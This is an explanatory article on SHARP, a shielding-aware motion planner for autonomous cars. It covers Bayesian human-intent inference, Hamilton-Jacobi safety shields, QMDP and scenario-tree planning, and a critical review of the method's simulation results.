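# Shielding-Aware Robust Planning (SHARP), by Haimin Hu, Kensuke Nakamura and Jaime Fernández Fisac

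## Robot safety shields before 2021 and what they cost

Shielding-Aware Robust Planning (SHARP) is a motion-planning method for robots that share space with people and use a safety shield. The shield replaces the robot's chosen action with a safe one only if the chosen action could lead to an unavoidable collision. Haimin Hu, Kensuke Nakamura and Jaime Fernández Fisac of Princeton University designed SHARP so that a robot can anticipate these replacements while it plans and avoid unnecessary ones.

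Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021) illustrate the problem in *SHARP* with the example of an autonomous car trying to overtake a distracted driver. With a planner that lacks a formal safety guarantee, the two cars collide. A shield prevents the collision but repeatedly interrupts the maneuver, which reduces performance and comfort. With SHARP, the autonomous car overtakes while relying on the shield as little as possible. The peer-reviewed version appeared in IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters in April 2022.

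SHARP draws on two older lines of work, one in which robots predict what people will probably do and another in which robots guard against anything people could do.

### Predicting what a person will do

A popular way to keep a robot from hitting people is to predict where they will go and plan around the prediction. The planner either caps the predicted probability of a collision (a chance constraint) or adds a penalty for coming close. Both need a probability for each thing the person might do next. Hu and colleagues get it from the Boltzmann model, a rule from cognitive science for people who usually, but not always, choose well:

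P(u | x, β, θ) = exp(−β · Q(x, u; θ)) / Σ exp(−β · Q(x, u′; θ))

Here x is the joint state of robot and human, u is the human's action, and the sum runs over every action u′ available to the human. The parameter θ represents the human's intent. In the overtaking example, it is a number between 0 and 1 that blends two objectives, driving in the left lane and driving in the right lane, each at a cruising speed of 30 m/s. The rationality parameter β sets how strongly the human favors the best action, from choosing at random when β = 0 to almost always choosing the best action when β is very large.

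Q is a cost here, because the minus sign in the exponent makes the action with the lowest Q the most likely. This can mislead readers, since Hu and colleagues call Q a state-action value function, a name usually used for something to maximize. Some earlier papers write the same model with a plus sign and a Q that measures utility.

The robot does not know β or θ, so it keeps a belief, which is a joint probability distribution over the two. Each time it observes a human action, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each pair (β, θ) by the probability of the observed action under that pair, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A second step allows for the chance that the human's intent or predictability has changed in the meantime.

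Suppose a human driver can only drift left or right, drifting toward the intended lane has a cost of 0, drifting away from it has a cost of 2, and β is 1. A driver who wants the left lane then drifts left with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88, and a driver who wants the right lane drifts left with probability 0.12. If the robot starts at 50 percent for each intent and sees the driver drift left, it raises its estimate for the left lane to 88 percent. If drivers change their minds between time steps 10 percent of the time, that estimate falls to 80 percent for the next step. With β at 0.1, the same drift would have raised the estimate only from 50 to 55 percent, because a nearly random driver's movements are weak evidence of intent.

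The robot also updates its estimate of β when a driver does something unexpected. Suppose the robot is certain that a driver wants the left lane, and thinks β is equally likely to be 1 or 0.1. A drift to the right has probability 0.12 if β is 1 and 0.45 if β is 0.1, so after seeing one, the robot lowers its belief in β = 1 from 50 to 21 percent, and its predictions spread out over more of the road.

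Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, built a safety method on this effect. They treated β as a measure of how well the robot's model explains the person, regardless of how rational the person actually is. Someone who walks around an obstacle that the robot has not detected looks irrational under its model, so the robot should rely less on the model and leave more room. About ten candidate values of β were enough for the robot to infer it in real time. The planner then rejected any point on a path where the predicted chance of a collision exceeded 1 percent.

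To test it, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them against a simulated quadcopter. They compared the adaptive robot with two whose β stayed fixed at 0.05 (low confidence in the model) or 10 (high confidence). When people walked straight to a goal included in the robot's model, all three robots performed about equally well. When people detoured around a coffee spill missing from the robot's map, the model predicted their paths wrongly. The adaptive robot still almost always kept a safe distance and reached its goal sooner than the other two, which came closer to the walker.

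It does not close the gap entirely, because a planner of this kind accepts some risk by design and estimates that risk with the same model that may be failing. Fisac and colleagues also approximated the collision probability of a whole path by its highest value at any single moment. They acknowledge that this is optimistic and rely on constant replanning to correct it. If the person does something to which the model assigned almost no probability, the robot may detect it too late. Engineers of self-driving cars call this the long tail, meaning that there are very many kinds of strange event, each of them rare. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of shielding methods, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) accept probabilistic guarantees for a robot vacuum cleaner, where an occasional failure does limited harm, but consider them a poor fit for driving.

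### Guarding against everything a person could do

A shield starts from a failure set F, which contains the joint states of the robot and the human that must never occur. In the overtaking example, a state belongs to F if the longitudinal gap between the cars is under 5.5 m and the lateral gap is under 2.0 m, or if the robot is more than 3.7 m from the road's center line.

Staying out of F at this instant is not enough. A robot car that follows another in the same lane, at a gap of 6 m and closing at 10 m/s, has not failed yet, but it has half a meter and a twentieth of a second left, and no braking or steering will save it. The shield therefore works with a smaller region, the safe set Ω. It has no state in common with F, and it comes with a safety policy πˢ, a rule that assigns the robot an action in every state, such that

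if x₀ ∈ Ω and the robot always applies uᴿ = πˢ(x), then xₜ ∈ Ω for all t > 0 and every uᴴ ∈ Uᴴ.

A robot that starts anywhere in Ω and follows the safety policy stays in Ω forever, whatever the human does within the assumed limits Uᴴ on acceleration and lateral movement. Control theorists call such a region a robust controlled-invariant set.

The robot does not have to follow the safety policy all the time. It also has a nominal planner, which pursues the actual task and proposes an action ũ at each time step. With f(x, uᴿ, uᴴ) for the state that follows when robot and human act, the shield applies this switching rule:

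- if f(x, ũ, uᴴ) ∈ Ω for every uᴴ ∈ Uᴴ, the robot carries out ũ;
- otherwise the robot carries out πˢ(x).

A time step on which the shield applies πˢ(x) is an override, or in the paper's term a shielding event.

The guarantee follows by induction. Suppose the state is in Ω now. If the shield lets the proposal through, it has already checked that every possible human response leaves the next state in Ω. If it overrides, the safety policy keeps the next state in Ω by definition. Either way the next state is in Ω, so the same argument applies at the next step. The argument doesn't depend on how ũ was chosen, so the robot never enters F even if the planner is poorly designed, badly trained or built to cause a crash. Hsu and colleagues prove a general version for any shield with a fallback policy, a monitor that checks proposed actions against it, and a rule for intervening. They also point out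 that such a shield may never use its fallback, but must keep it available.

The guarantee holds only if the robot starts inside Ω, its model of the vehicles is right, and the human stays within Uᴴ. Hsu and colleagues compare these conditions to an operational design domain, the self-driving industry's term for the stated conditions under which a system has to work, and reject the common complaint that shields promise absolute safety.

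### Computing the safe set

Everything now rests on finding Ω and πˢ. Hu and colleagues use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, present as a game between two players. The robot tries to stay out of the failure set and the human tries to force it in. The human in the game also has an informational advantage, because it can adapt to the robot's choice at every instant. Real people are not trying to crash, but a robot that survives this opponent survives any real driver within the same limits. The computation starts from a margin g(x), typically the distance to the failure set, with a negative sign inside it. It then works backward in time, repeating

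V(x) ← min { g(x), max over uᴿ of min over uᴴ of V(f(x, uᴿ, uᴴ)) }

until V stops changing. The final V(x) is the largest margin that the robot can be sure of keeping at all times from x onward, whatever the human does within the limits. States with V(x) ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set, and the action that achieves the maximum is the safety policy. A shield that uses this set is the least restrictive one possible under the assumptions, because every action it blocks could have led to a state with no guaranteed escape.

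Computing V is demanding because a computer usually stores it on a grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The overtaking example has only four state variables: the relative longitudinal position, the relative speed and the two lateral positions. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, still put the practical limit at about six. Their example of a car on a race track has five state variables and uses a grid of about 159 million points.

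Other families of shields give up the largest safe set to make computation easier. One family uses a control barrier function, which is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. The shield limits how fast the function's value may fall and picks the permitted action closest to the planner's proposal, which gives smooth corrections instead of abrupt switches. Finding a valid function is hard. Wang and colleagues applied a standard method to their race car, and the resulting region included many unsafe states because the method ignores limits on acceleration and turning.

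Predictive filters search at every time step for a short plan that starts as close as possible to the proposed action and ends in a region already known to be safe. Shields with a backup policy are simpler. They simulate a fixed maneuver, such as braking to a stop, from the state the proposed action would lead to, and allow the action if the maneuver ends safely. A poor backup maneuver causes frequent overrides. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, point out that these shields can also be too cautious because they test the backup maneuver rather than the planner's own course, so they can interrupt a plan that would have stayed safe.

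SHARP assumes only that the robot has some valid shield, and in principle any of these will do.

### Over-caution and needless overrides

Shielding can cost performance in two quite different ways, and only one of them is SHARP's concern.

A shield can be over-cautious because of its safe set. If Ω must keep the robot safe against anything a human driver could physically do, it may leave the robot very little room to move. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that took the off-ramp after failing to find a safe merge onto a moderately busy highway. In *Negotiation-Aware Reachability-Based Safety Verification for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Scenarios*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2021) judge standard reachability too conservative for self-driving for this reason, and use predictions of human behavior to adjust how conservative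 it is as the car drives.

In *Prediction-Based Reachability for Collision Avoidance in Autonomous Driving*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2020) compared two safety shields for a robot car in simulation. The worst-case shield used a single safe set that allowed for everything the other driver could physically do. The prediction-based shield sorted drivers' accelerations and turning rates into six modes, such as braking or turning left, with a separate safe set for each, and switched between these sets according to a prediction of what the other car was doing. They tested both shields in three cases at a T-intersection and three at a roundabout. In five of the six, the worst-case shield pushed the robot car farther from its planned path. In one roundabout case, using predictions cut both the average deviation and the time spent avoiding the other car by 37 percent. The two shields prevented close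 approaches almost equally well.

These figures overstate the benefit of prediction, because the other car in the simulations drove exactly as predicted. On a real road, a shield that covers only the smaller set of human actions gives a probabilistic guarantee instead of a worst-case one, and it no longer protects against rare actions outside that set.

In the sixth case, the prediction-based shield steered the robot away from an oncoming car at the intersection and up against a curb. A second shield, for curbs, then took over and drove the robot even farther from its path, until it could no longer get back. As a remedy, Li and colleagues call for a better planner above the shield rather than a better safe set.

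The other drawback is needless overrides, which can arise even when the safe set is as large as possible. Most planners are shielding-agnostic, meaning they leave the shield out of their model of the future. In the overtaking example, such a planner finds an efficient route past the human, assuming the robot will follow it. If the route touches the edge of the safe set, the shield overrides it with a maneuver the planner did not account for. The planner then replans from the new position, proposes much the same route, and triggers the shield again. Hsu and colleagues describe the result as chattering, erratic motion along the boundary of the safe set.

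These overrides tend to be inefficient because the safety policy optimizes only distance from failure. The optimal safety policy for Wang and colleagues' race car always uses full acceleration or full braking, along with the largest available change in turning rate. This is reasonable in an emergency, but wasteful when a slightly different plan would have avoided the emergency.

According to a theoretical result in *The Safety Filter*, a robot behind an ideal, least restrictive shield can still perform as well as any robot that meets the same safety requirement. Achieving this requires the best policy for acting through the shield. A planner may miss that policy, and so lose performance, if its model describes a robot without a shield.

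Others had tried to make a planner take account of its shield before SHARP. Hsu and colleagues credit Akametalu and co-workers, who added the reachability value V to a learning robot's reward and found that the shield intervened less often, and Leung and co-workers, who gave a car's planner knowledge of its Hamilton-Jacobi shield. SHARP extends the idea to a broader class of shields and combines it with the robot's belief about the human, so that the robot can weigh how likely each override is. It changes the nominal planner, whose model of the future now includes the shield's overrides, but leaves the safe set, the safety policy and the switching rule as they were, along with any over-caution they contain.

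## The 2021 method: putting the shield inside the plan

SHARP rests on a single optimization problem. At every time step, the robot looks N steps ahead and searches for the plan with the lowest expected cost:

minimize over π₀, …, π_N₋₁:  E[ ℓ(x₀, uᴿ₀) + … + ℓ(x_N₋₁, uᴿ_N₋₁) + ℓ_F(x_N) ]

The designer chooses ℓ, the cost of one time step, and ℓ_F, the cost of the state in which the plan ends. The expectation E averages over the human's possible intents, degrees of predictability and actions. Three conditions hold at every step k:

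- xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uᴿₖ, uᴴₖ), so each state follows from the one before and from what robot and human do;
- bₖ₊₁ = g(bₖ, xₖ, uᴴₖ), where b is the belief and g is the Bayesian update;
- uᴿₖ = πₖ(xₖ, bₖ) if the shield would let that action through, and uᴿₖ = πˢ(xₖ) otherwise.

Each πₖ is a rule that assigns an action to every state and belief the robot might have at step k, so a plan can depend on things the robot has yet to learn.

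The last condition puts the shield inside the plan, so the cost ℓ applies to the action the robot would actually carry out, which may differ from the one the planner proposed. The problem needs no separate collision penalty, because no action that comes out of a valid shield leads to a collision.

The expectation in the planning problem weights human actions by their probability, while the shield accounts for any action within the assumed limits, however improbable. The human's likely behavior therefore affects how often the robot reaches a state where the shield intervenes, but not what the shield does there.

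An invented example shows what the shield condition changes. A robot car is behind a slower driver. Overtaking normally carries a penalty of 10, but with probability 0.2 the driver moves in a way that triggers an override, and the penalty is then 60. Staying behind carries a penalty of 18. The robot can also watch the driver for a while, which adds a penalty of 4 and reveals whether overtaking would trigger the override.

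| Plan | Expected cost if the model leaves out overrides | Expected cost with overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Overtake at once | 10 | 0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · 60 = 20 |
| Follow | 18 | 18 |
| Watch, then overtake or follow | 4 + 10 = 14 | 4 + 0.8 · 10 + 0.2 · 18 = 15.6 |

A shielding-agnostic planner compares 10 with 18 and overtakes, although overtaking has the highest cost once the shield is included. It rejects watching, which would add 4, because in its model nothing the robot could learn would change its decision. A planner that includes the shield but ignores future beliefs compares 20 with 18 and follows. Only a planner that includes both chooses to watch, which brings the total cost down to 15.6. Watching is the best choice as long as its own cost is below 6.4.

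### Why the exact problem is out of reach

In principle, dynamic programming solves the problem exactly by starting at the last step, finding the best action for every state and belief, and working backward. The difficulty is the number of beliefs. If the robot considers 10 combinations of intent and predictability, describing a belief takes nine numbers, because the 10 probabilities sum to 1. The overtaking example adds four state variables, so the table of solutions would have 13 dimensions.

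Starting from the present and listing every possible future is no easier. At each step, the human has one of several parameter values and takes one of several actions, so the number of scenarios is

(parameter values × human actions)^N.

With 10 parameter values, 5 actions and 10 steps, that is 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷. Hu and colleagues therefore approximate the problem twice. They compute a crude solution for the whole horizon in advance, then use it to guide a more careful calculation over the next few steps while the robot drives.

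### The table computed in advance

The crude solution uses QMDP, which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling introduced in 1995 for decisions under partial information. It treats the human's intent and predictability as known exactly from the next time step on, so it no longer needs to plan over beliefs. A computer can then calculate and store the lowest expected cost onward from each combination of state, robot action and parameter values (β, θ) on a grid. The calculation still includes the shield, the randomness in the human's actions and the chance that the human's parameters change.

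SHARP-QMDP is the simpler of the two SHARP planners. On the road, it looks up these costs, averages them over the robot's current belief, and chooses the action with the lowest average. It can already anticipate overrides, and it needs very little computation while driving.

But its estimates are too optimistic. *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (Krale, Koops and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the general problem with a guessing game. An agent has to guess which of two equally likely states it is in, and earns 1 if it is correct. It can wait before guessing, but waiting reveals nothing, so the best it can do is guess and earn 0.5 on average. The QMDP assumption implies that the agent will know the state after waiting one step, so it values waiting at 0.9 or more, after a small discount for the delay. An agent that acts on this estimate waits at every step and never earns anything.

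The same weakness appears in the overtaking example. Suppose the robot has to watch the driver for eight time steps, at a cost of 1 each, before it learns anything. Watching then costs 8 + 11.6 = 19.6, so the robot should follow instead, at a cost of 18. But SHARP-QMDP assumes the robot will have the answer after one step, so it puts the cost of watching at 1 + 11.6 = 12.6 and has the robot watch.

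A QMDP planner also doesn't seek information, because it assumes it will receive all of it regardless of its actions. According to *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025), any reduction in uncertainty is incidental. The main SHARP planner, SHARP-SMPC, addresses this optimism by tracking the belief through several future steps.

### A tree of at most 70 nodes

SHARP-SMPC plans over a scenario tree. Each node contains a possible future state, the belief the robot would have there, and the probability of getting there. Hu and colleagues limit the tree to 70 nodes and build it as follows:

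1. The root holds the current state and belief.
2. From the root, the algorithm simulates one future up to a fixed horizon. The simulated robot takes the SHARP-QMDP action unless the shield would override it. In that case, it takes the safety policy's action and the algorithm marks the node as a shielding node. The simulated human takes the most probable action under the belief at that node.
3. The algorithm returns to an existing node, tries several other human actions there, and simulates each of them to the horizon. It keeps the future whose states and beliefs differ most from those already in the tree.
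4. It repeats this until the tree is full, then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1 at each time step.

The long simulations are meant to catch overrides that lie some way ahead. A tree that split in two at every step would need 63 nodes to cover five steps, or one second at Hu and colleagues' time step of 0.2 s. SHARP's tree splits rarely, so it covers a longer period with the same number of nodes.

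Hu and colleagues also depart from common practice by choosing futures that differ from one another, because differences between trajectories come largely from different overrides. Earlier methods extended the tree toward the most probable futures. These may all be alike, and the tree might never include a rare swerve that triggers an override.

The branches also account for how the robot's belief could change. In the earlier example, the driver drifts toward the intended lane with probability 0.88. Suppose the robot gives the left lane a probability of 60 percent. The driver will most likely drift left, which would raise the robot's belief in the left lane to 92 percent. If the tree contained only this future, the robot would plan as though its best guess were certain to be confirmed. On a branch where the driver drifts right, the belief falls to 17 percent, and the robot can prepare a different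 response.

This selection makes the weights in the tree only rough. If the tree contained two futures, with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.03, rescaling would turn them into 0.91 and 0.09. The ratio stays the same, but the planner treats an override with a 3 percent chance as if it had a 9 percent chance. However, one sampled action may also represent many similar ones that the tree leaves out.

### Finding the best actions in the tree

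The simulated robot actions are only a starting point, and the planner has to improve them within a fraction of a second. Two simplifications make this possible.

First, the planner linearizes the vehicle dynamics around each simulated trajectory, so that a small change in steering or acceleration produces a proportional change in the next state. This approximation is accurate near the simulated trajectory and less accurate further away.

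The method also treats the human's cost Q as a quadratic function of the human's action. Under the Boltzmann model, the human's action then follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) centered on the best action for the given intent. When the dynamics are linear, the costs quadratic and the noise Gaussian, the best plan is the same as if the human were sure to take the average action, a classic result called certainty equivalence. The planner therefore needs only one predicted trajectory for each pair (β, θ), weighted by the belief in that pair, instead of many random samples.

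The robot will not know which of these pairs is true, so its action at a node has to work for all of them. Futures that pass through the same node must also share the same robot action there. Otherwise, the planner could choose an action that depends on what the human does later.

As a side effect, the calculation leaves out the width of the bell curve, which the rationality parameter β controls. An erratic driver and a predictable one with the same intent have the same average action. β still affects the plan, but only through the branch probabilities and how the belief changes along each branch.

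Certainty equivalence also requires a problem without constraints. Hu and colleagues derive it without the shield and then add the shield back, so it holds only approximately in the final problem.

### Turning the shield into a linear constraint

The shield is an if-then rule. Fast optimizers handle such rules badly because a tiny change in a planned action can switch the shield on and abruptly change the rest of the trajectory. SHARP-SMPC replaces the rule with a smooth condition at each shielding node.

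Near such a node, the planner approximates the edge of the safe set Ω by a straight boundary through the node's state. To decide which side is safe, it computes where the safety policy would take the system in one step. The vector n from the current state to that next state points to the safe side. If δx is the deviation from the node's state, then h(δx) = nᵀδx measures how far the system is on the safe side, and the condition is

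h(next δx) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(δx), with γ between 0 and 1.

This is a control barrier function in discrete time, a form that Agrawal and Sreenath, in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, developed and applied to two-legged walking robots. If γ is 0.2 and h is 5 now, h must be at least 4 at the next step. If γ is 1, the system may go all the way to the boundary in one step. In general, such conditions lead to nonlinear problems that take longer to solve. Because SHARP uses linearized dynamics and a straight boundary, the condition becomes

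nᵀ[(A + (γ − 1)I)δx + Bᴿδuᴿ + Bᴴδuᴴ] ≥ 0,

where A, Bᴿ and Bᴴ describe how the next state responds to changes in the state, the robot's action and the human's action. This is linear in everything the planner can choose.

The optimizer can meet the condition by planning an emergency maneuver at the shielding node, which adds a lot to the objective it minimizes. It can also change earlier actions so that the robot reaches that node with a larger h, where the condition leaves more freedom. If the earlier change adds less to the objective, the optimizer chooses it, and the robot may avoid the override.

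The condition only approximates the shield. It accepts any action that keeps the system on the safe side, whereas the real shield applies one particular action, often an extreme one. The plan may therefore underestimate how much an override reduces performance. The algorithm also fixes the list of shielding nodes before optimizing, so an improved plan may trigger an override at a node without the condition.

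The robot can only accelerate and steer so hard, so at some nodes no available action may satisfy the condition, and the optimizer would then return no plan. SHARP therefore uses a soft constraint, which the plan may violate if it has to. Relaxing the constraint does not endanger anyone, because its only purpose is to predict overrides. *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning* (Hu, Isele and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about a later planner with a similar constraint.

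### Looking beyond the tree, and replanning

A plan that covers only a few seconds can undervalue overtaking, because it includes the cost of changing lanes and accelerating but not the benefit of being past the slower car. SHARP-SMPC therefore adds the QMDP estimate at the end of each branch as the expected cost of what follows. This brings back some of the table's optimism, but only for the period after the tree ends.

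The problem is now a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly and reliably. On a laptop, Hu and colleagues solved it in 60 milliseconds on average, well under the time step of 0.2 seconds. The robot submits only the first action of the plan to the shield. At the next time step, it observes what the human did, updates its belief, builds a new tree and solves the problem again. Errors in the linearized dynamics or the predicted human actions therefore have little time to build up.

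### Why the approximations do not endanger anyone

SHARP uses the shield in two forms. The planner contains an approximate copy that predicts overrides. The real shield applies the exact switching rule to each of the planner's actions before the robot carries it out. It works with any planner, including one that is wrong about the future.

Suppose the tree leaves out a future in which the human suddenly swerves toward the robot. The planner may then propose to pull alongside when it should have waited. The real shield checks this proposal against every human action within the limits, including the swerve, and overrides it if necessary. The robot loses time or comfort because it did not foresee the override, but it does not crash. If the tree contains an override that would never have happened, the robot is more cautious than it needs to be, and again loses only time or comfort. The real shield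 does not use the belief, so a robot that is confidently wrong about a driver's intent has the same protection.

This division of labor lets Hu and colleagues prove safety without proving anything about the quality of the plan. They use simulations, rather than a theorem, to support the claim that SHARP lowers the cost.

As usual with a shield, the guarantee holds only if the robot starts inside a valid safe set, the vehicle model is correct and the human stays within the limits. The robot must also know the true state, including the other car's position and speed. The 2021 model leaves out wind and other disturbances, while the 2023 planner accounts for them within fixed bounds. Hsu and colleagues say that perfect observation is always a simplification, but an acceptable one in many settings, and they name sensor noise and blocked views as exceptions.

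They also caution that engineers who use a discrete-time model have to make sure the system stays safe between time steps. Two cars approaching each other at 10 m/s come 2 m closer during each SHARP time step.

### A human who does not react

SHARP-SMPC's most consequential simplification is to make the human's cost Q depend only on the human's own state, so the modeled driver behaves as if the robot were not there. In the original problem, Q depends on the joint state, so a driver might slow down when the robot pulls out.

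Hu and colleagues make this assumption for speed. If the driver reacted, every change in the robot's plan would change the probabilities of the driver's actions, so the planner could not set those probabilities before optimizing.

They describe the assumption as conservative. Fisac and colleagues made the same assumption for their quadcopter, and argued that a person who avoids the robot can only make things easier. This is true of a driver who makes room, but less convincing for one who speeds up to close the gap, since the robot will then have overestimated its chance of overtaking. The shield still prevents a collision, but the robot may start a maneuver it has to abandon.

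The assumption also limits what the robot can learn. A real driver might show that they are willing to yield if the robot edged toward the other lane. The modeled driver would do the same thing whatever the robot did, so SHARP-SMPC assigns no value to such a test. It can plan to wait for information, as in the invented example, but not to act in order to get it. Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, name this as a shortcoming of SHARP and similar planners, and later planners model human reactions.

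Hu and colleagues reply that the robot detects unmodeled reactions indirectly. A driver who brakes for the robot appears to act against the modeled intent, so the robot lowers its estimate of β and makes less confident predictions. They also tested SHARP with a simulated driver who reacts to the robot. But the robot can infer from a lower β only that its model fits badly, not whether the driver is making room or closing the gap. The robot may also mistake a reaction for an intent. If a driver moves right to let it pass, the robot may conclude that the driver wanted the right lane. The resulting prediction works while the robot keeps overtaking, but it can fail if the robot drops back and the driver returns to the left.

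## The driving simulations of 2021 and 2022

To find out how much a robot gains by anticipating overrides, Hu and colleagues had four planners drive the same simulated car:

- the ablation planner, which predicts the human's movements but has no safety term, and so leaves all collision avoidance to the shield;
- the baseline planner, which adds a penalty for predicted states inside the failure set;
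- SHARP-QMDP, which looks up its actions in the table computed in advance;
- SHARP-SMPC, which optimizes over the scenario tree.

All four planners used the same Hamilton-Jacobi shield and inferred the human's intent and predictability in the same way, so neither the shield nor the inference can explain a difference between them. Hu and colleagues also tuned the baseline planner's penalty by searching a grid of weights for one that worked well, because a small penalty would have left it close to the ablation planner and a very large one would have made the robot hang back.

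### Three tests

Each planner drove 50 trials in each of three tests. The first was the highway overtaking example. The second took place at an intersection, where the human might stop, go straight or turn right. In both, the human's car followed trajectories recorded in real traffic, taken from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. The third test repeated the overtaking example with a simulated driver who could react to the robot.

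The average solving time of 60 milliseconds fits well within the time step of 0.2 seconds, although an average can hide occasional slow steps.

The simulated car followed a bicycle model, which treats each pair of wheels as a single wheel and represents steering more realistically than the four-variable model used for planning. Hu and colleagues also used the four-variable model to define the failure set and compute the shield for the overtaking example. The shield's guarantee requires a correct vehicle model, so strictly speaking it does not carry over to the simulated car.

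### How the planners were scored

The main measure is the closed-loop cost J, which adds up the task cost ℓ over the actions the robot actually carried out, overrides included. For each planner, Hu and colleagues calculated

cost reduction = 100% · (J of the ablation planner − J of this planner) / J of the ablation planner.

If the ablation planner's cost in a trial is 200 and another planner's cost is 150, the second planner's cost reduction is 25 percent.

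The other measure, which Hu and colleagues call shielding frequency, is the percentage of time steps on which the shield overrode the planner. The same number of overrides gives a lower frequency in a longer trial. Ten overrides, for example, give 20 percent in a 10-second trial and 10 percent in a 20-second trial.

Neither measure counts collisions, because the shield is supposed to prevent them for all four planners.

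### Results

Hu and colleagues present the results as box plots, which show the median and the middle half of the trials. In the overtaking test with recorded drivers, they report that both SHARP planners had lower costs and less frequent overrides than the baseline planner. Both also outperformed it with the reacting driver. For the intersection, they plot the two measures but do not compare the planners in the text.

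The comparison with the baseline planner matters more than the one with the ablation planner, which makes no attempt to avoid the other car.

SHARP-QMDP beat the baseline planner in both overtaking tests and needed very little computation while driving, so a robot with a slow computer could get some of the benefit from the table alone.

It is hard to tell how much of SHARP-SMPC's advantage over the baseline planner comes from accounting for the shield, because their scenario trees also differ. The ablation and baseline planners use a method that Arcari, Hewing and Zeilinger published in 2020. SHARP-SMPC builds its tree using long simulated futures chosen to be unlike one another, and adds the QMDP estimate at the end of each branch. The four planners did not include a version of SHARP-SMPC that was identical except for ignoring the shield, which would have isolated the effect. SHARP-QMDP's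 results are some evidence that accounting for the shield helps, because that planner beats the baseline without using a tree, but it also plans further ahead.

### The claim of "at least 16%"

Hu and colleagues write in their introduction that SHARP improved performance on average by "at least 16%" over "the state-of-the-art SMPC baseline" in all the tests. They do not show the calculation, and it is unclear which baseline method they mean.

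The word "baseline" suggests that the 16 percent gain is over the planner with the collision penalty. But Hu and colleagues use "state-of-the-art" elsewhere for the method behind the ablation planner. The same gain over the ablation planner would be less impressive, because that planner leaves all collision avoidance to the shield.

If they mean the baseline planner, 16 could be a percentage or a number of percentage points, because they measure every cost reduction against the ablation planner. Suppose the ablation planner has a cost of 200, the baseline planner 160 and SHARP-SMPC 128. The baseline planner then reduces the cost by 20 percent and SHARP-SMPC reduces it by 36 percent. The gap is 16 percentage points, but SHARP-SMPC's cost is 20 percent lower than the baseline planner's.

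The box plots can't confirm or refute the claim, because they show medians and the claim is about averages. But Hu and colleagues have published their code, the recorded trajectories and a script that reproduces the results, so anyone with the right software can recalculate the claimed figure.

### One overtaking trial

One trial from the overtaking test illustrates where the differences come from. The robot is behind a human driver who is about to move into the right lane.

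SHARP-SMPC predicts this move. It keeps the robot in the left lane behind the human for the first 4.8 seconds (24 time steps), without triggering the shield. The robot overtakes once the human has left enough room. Waiting is penalized, but SHARP-SMPC's tree includes the overrides an early attempt might trigger and the information the robot will gain by waiting.

SHARP-QMDP also triggers few overrides, because its table includes the shield. It takes a more cautious path, which Hu and colleagues attribute to its assumption that all uncertainty about the human driver will vanish after one step. Under this assumption, waiting one more step would always reveal the driver's intent, so the planner may keep waiting after a good opportunity has appeared.

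The baseline planner triggers more shield overrides and takes a less efficient path, although it also predicts the human's behavior and tries to avoid a collision. It penalizes only predicted entry into the failure set, while the shield intervenes at the edge of the safe set, which can be much further from the other car. The baseline can therefore choose a path with no predicted failure that still triggers the shield.

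A heavier penalty does not solve this problem, because the distance at which the shield intervenes depends on the speeds and positions of both cars, and a single weight cannot reproduce that dependence. The baseline planner is also scored only on the task cost, although it minimizes the task cost plus the penalty, so any detour it makes to stay clear of a harmless situation worsens its score. Hu and colleagues similarly write that the penalty can interfere with the robot's actual goal.

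### How far the results reach

The percentages depend on a cost function that Hu and colleagues chose. Suppose one robot overtakes in 20 seconds without an override, and another does it in 12 seconds with four overrides. If the cost is the number of seconds plus 1 for each override, the second robot has the lower cost, 16 against 20. If each override adds 3, the first has the lower cost, 20 against 24. Hu and colleagues used the same cost function for all four planners, so the comparison is fair, but a given percentage reduction in cost does not correspond to a particular saving of time or a smoother ride. It would help to know whether the planners would rank the same under different weights, which users can set in the published code.

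Hu and colleagues also selected the highway recordings, filtering the dataset for 50 "representative highway overtaking scenarios". This is sensible for studying overtaking, but on an ordinary drive a robot may spend most of its time far from the edge of the safe set, where a planner that accounts for the shield has little advantage. The average benefit over a whole journey would probably be smaller.

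The tests involved no physical car or passengers, so the claim that SHARP makes the ride more comfortable is based on simulated maneuvers. The robot knew the other car's position and past actions exactly, an assumption that Hu and colleagues say is often unrealistic. They also tested only encounters between one robot and one human. The same theory covers several humans if the planner treats them as one combined system, but the number of possible futures then grows exponentially with the number of people. Hu and colleagues say that SHARP needs to scale better before it can run in real time with several humans.

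A different problem is that the recorded drivers cannot respond to the robot, although their changes of speed and lane are realistic. SHARP-SMPC assumes that the human ignores the robot, and in these two tests the assumption was exactly true. A real driver might have sped up to close a gap, which would have made some of the planned maneuvers fail. Conversely, if the robot pulls in front of a recorded car, that car keeps its speed where a real driver would have braked, so the shield may have to intervene when it would not need to with a real driver.

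The test with the reacting driver partly addresses this objection. Hu and colleagues simulated the driver with Stefan Krauß's 1998 car-following model, which traffic engineers also use in the simulator SUMO. They gave the driver a preferred acceleration of 3 m/s², a reaction time of 1 second and random variations in speed of 0.1 m/s. The driver also changed lanes at random. Both SHARP planners did better than the baseline planner, although neither modeled the driver's reactions.

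This is encouraging, but the driver's reactions were limited. In Krauß's standard model, drivers adjust their speed to the car ahead so that they can always stop in time. During most of an overtaking maneuver, the robot is behind or alongside the human, where this kind of driver does not respond to it, so the driver may have had little opportunity to react. The driver also changed lanes at random, not to make room for the robot or block it. SHARP may have succeeded in this test because it copes well with human reactions, or because few reactions took place.

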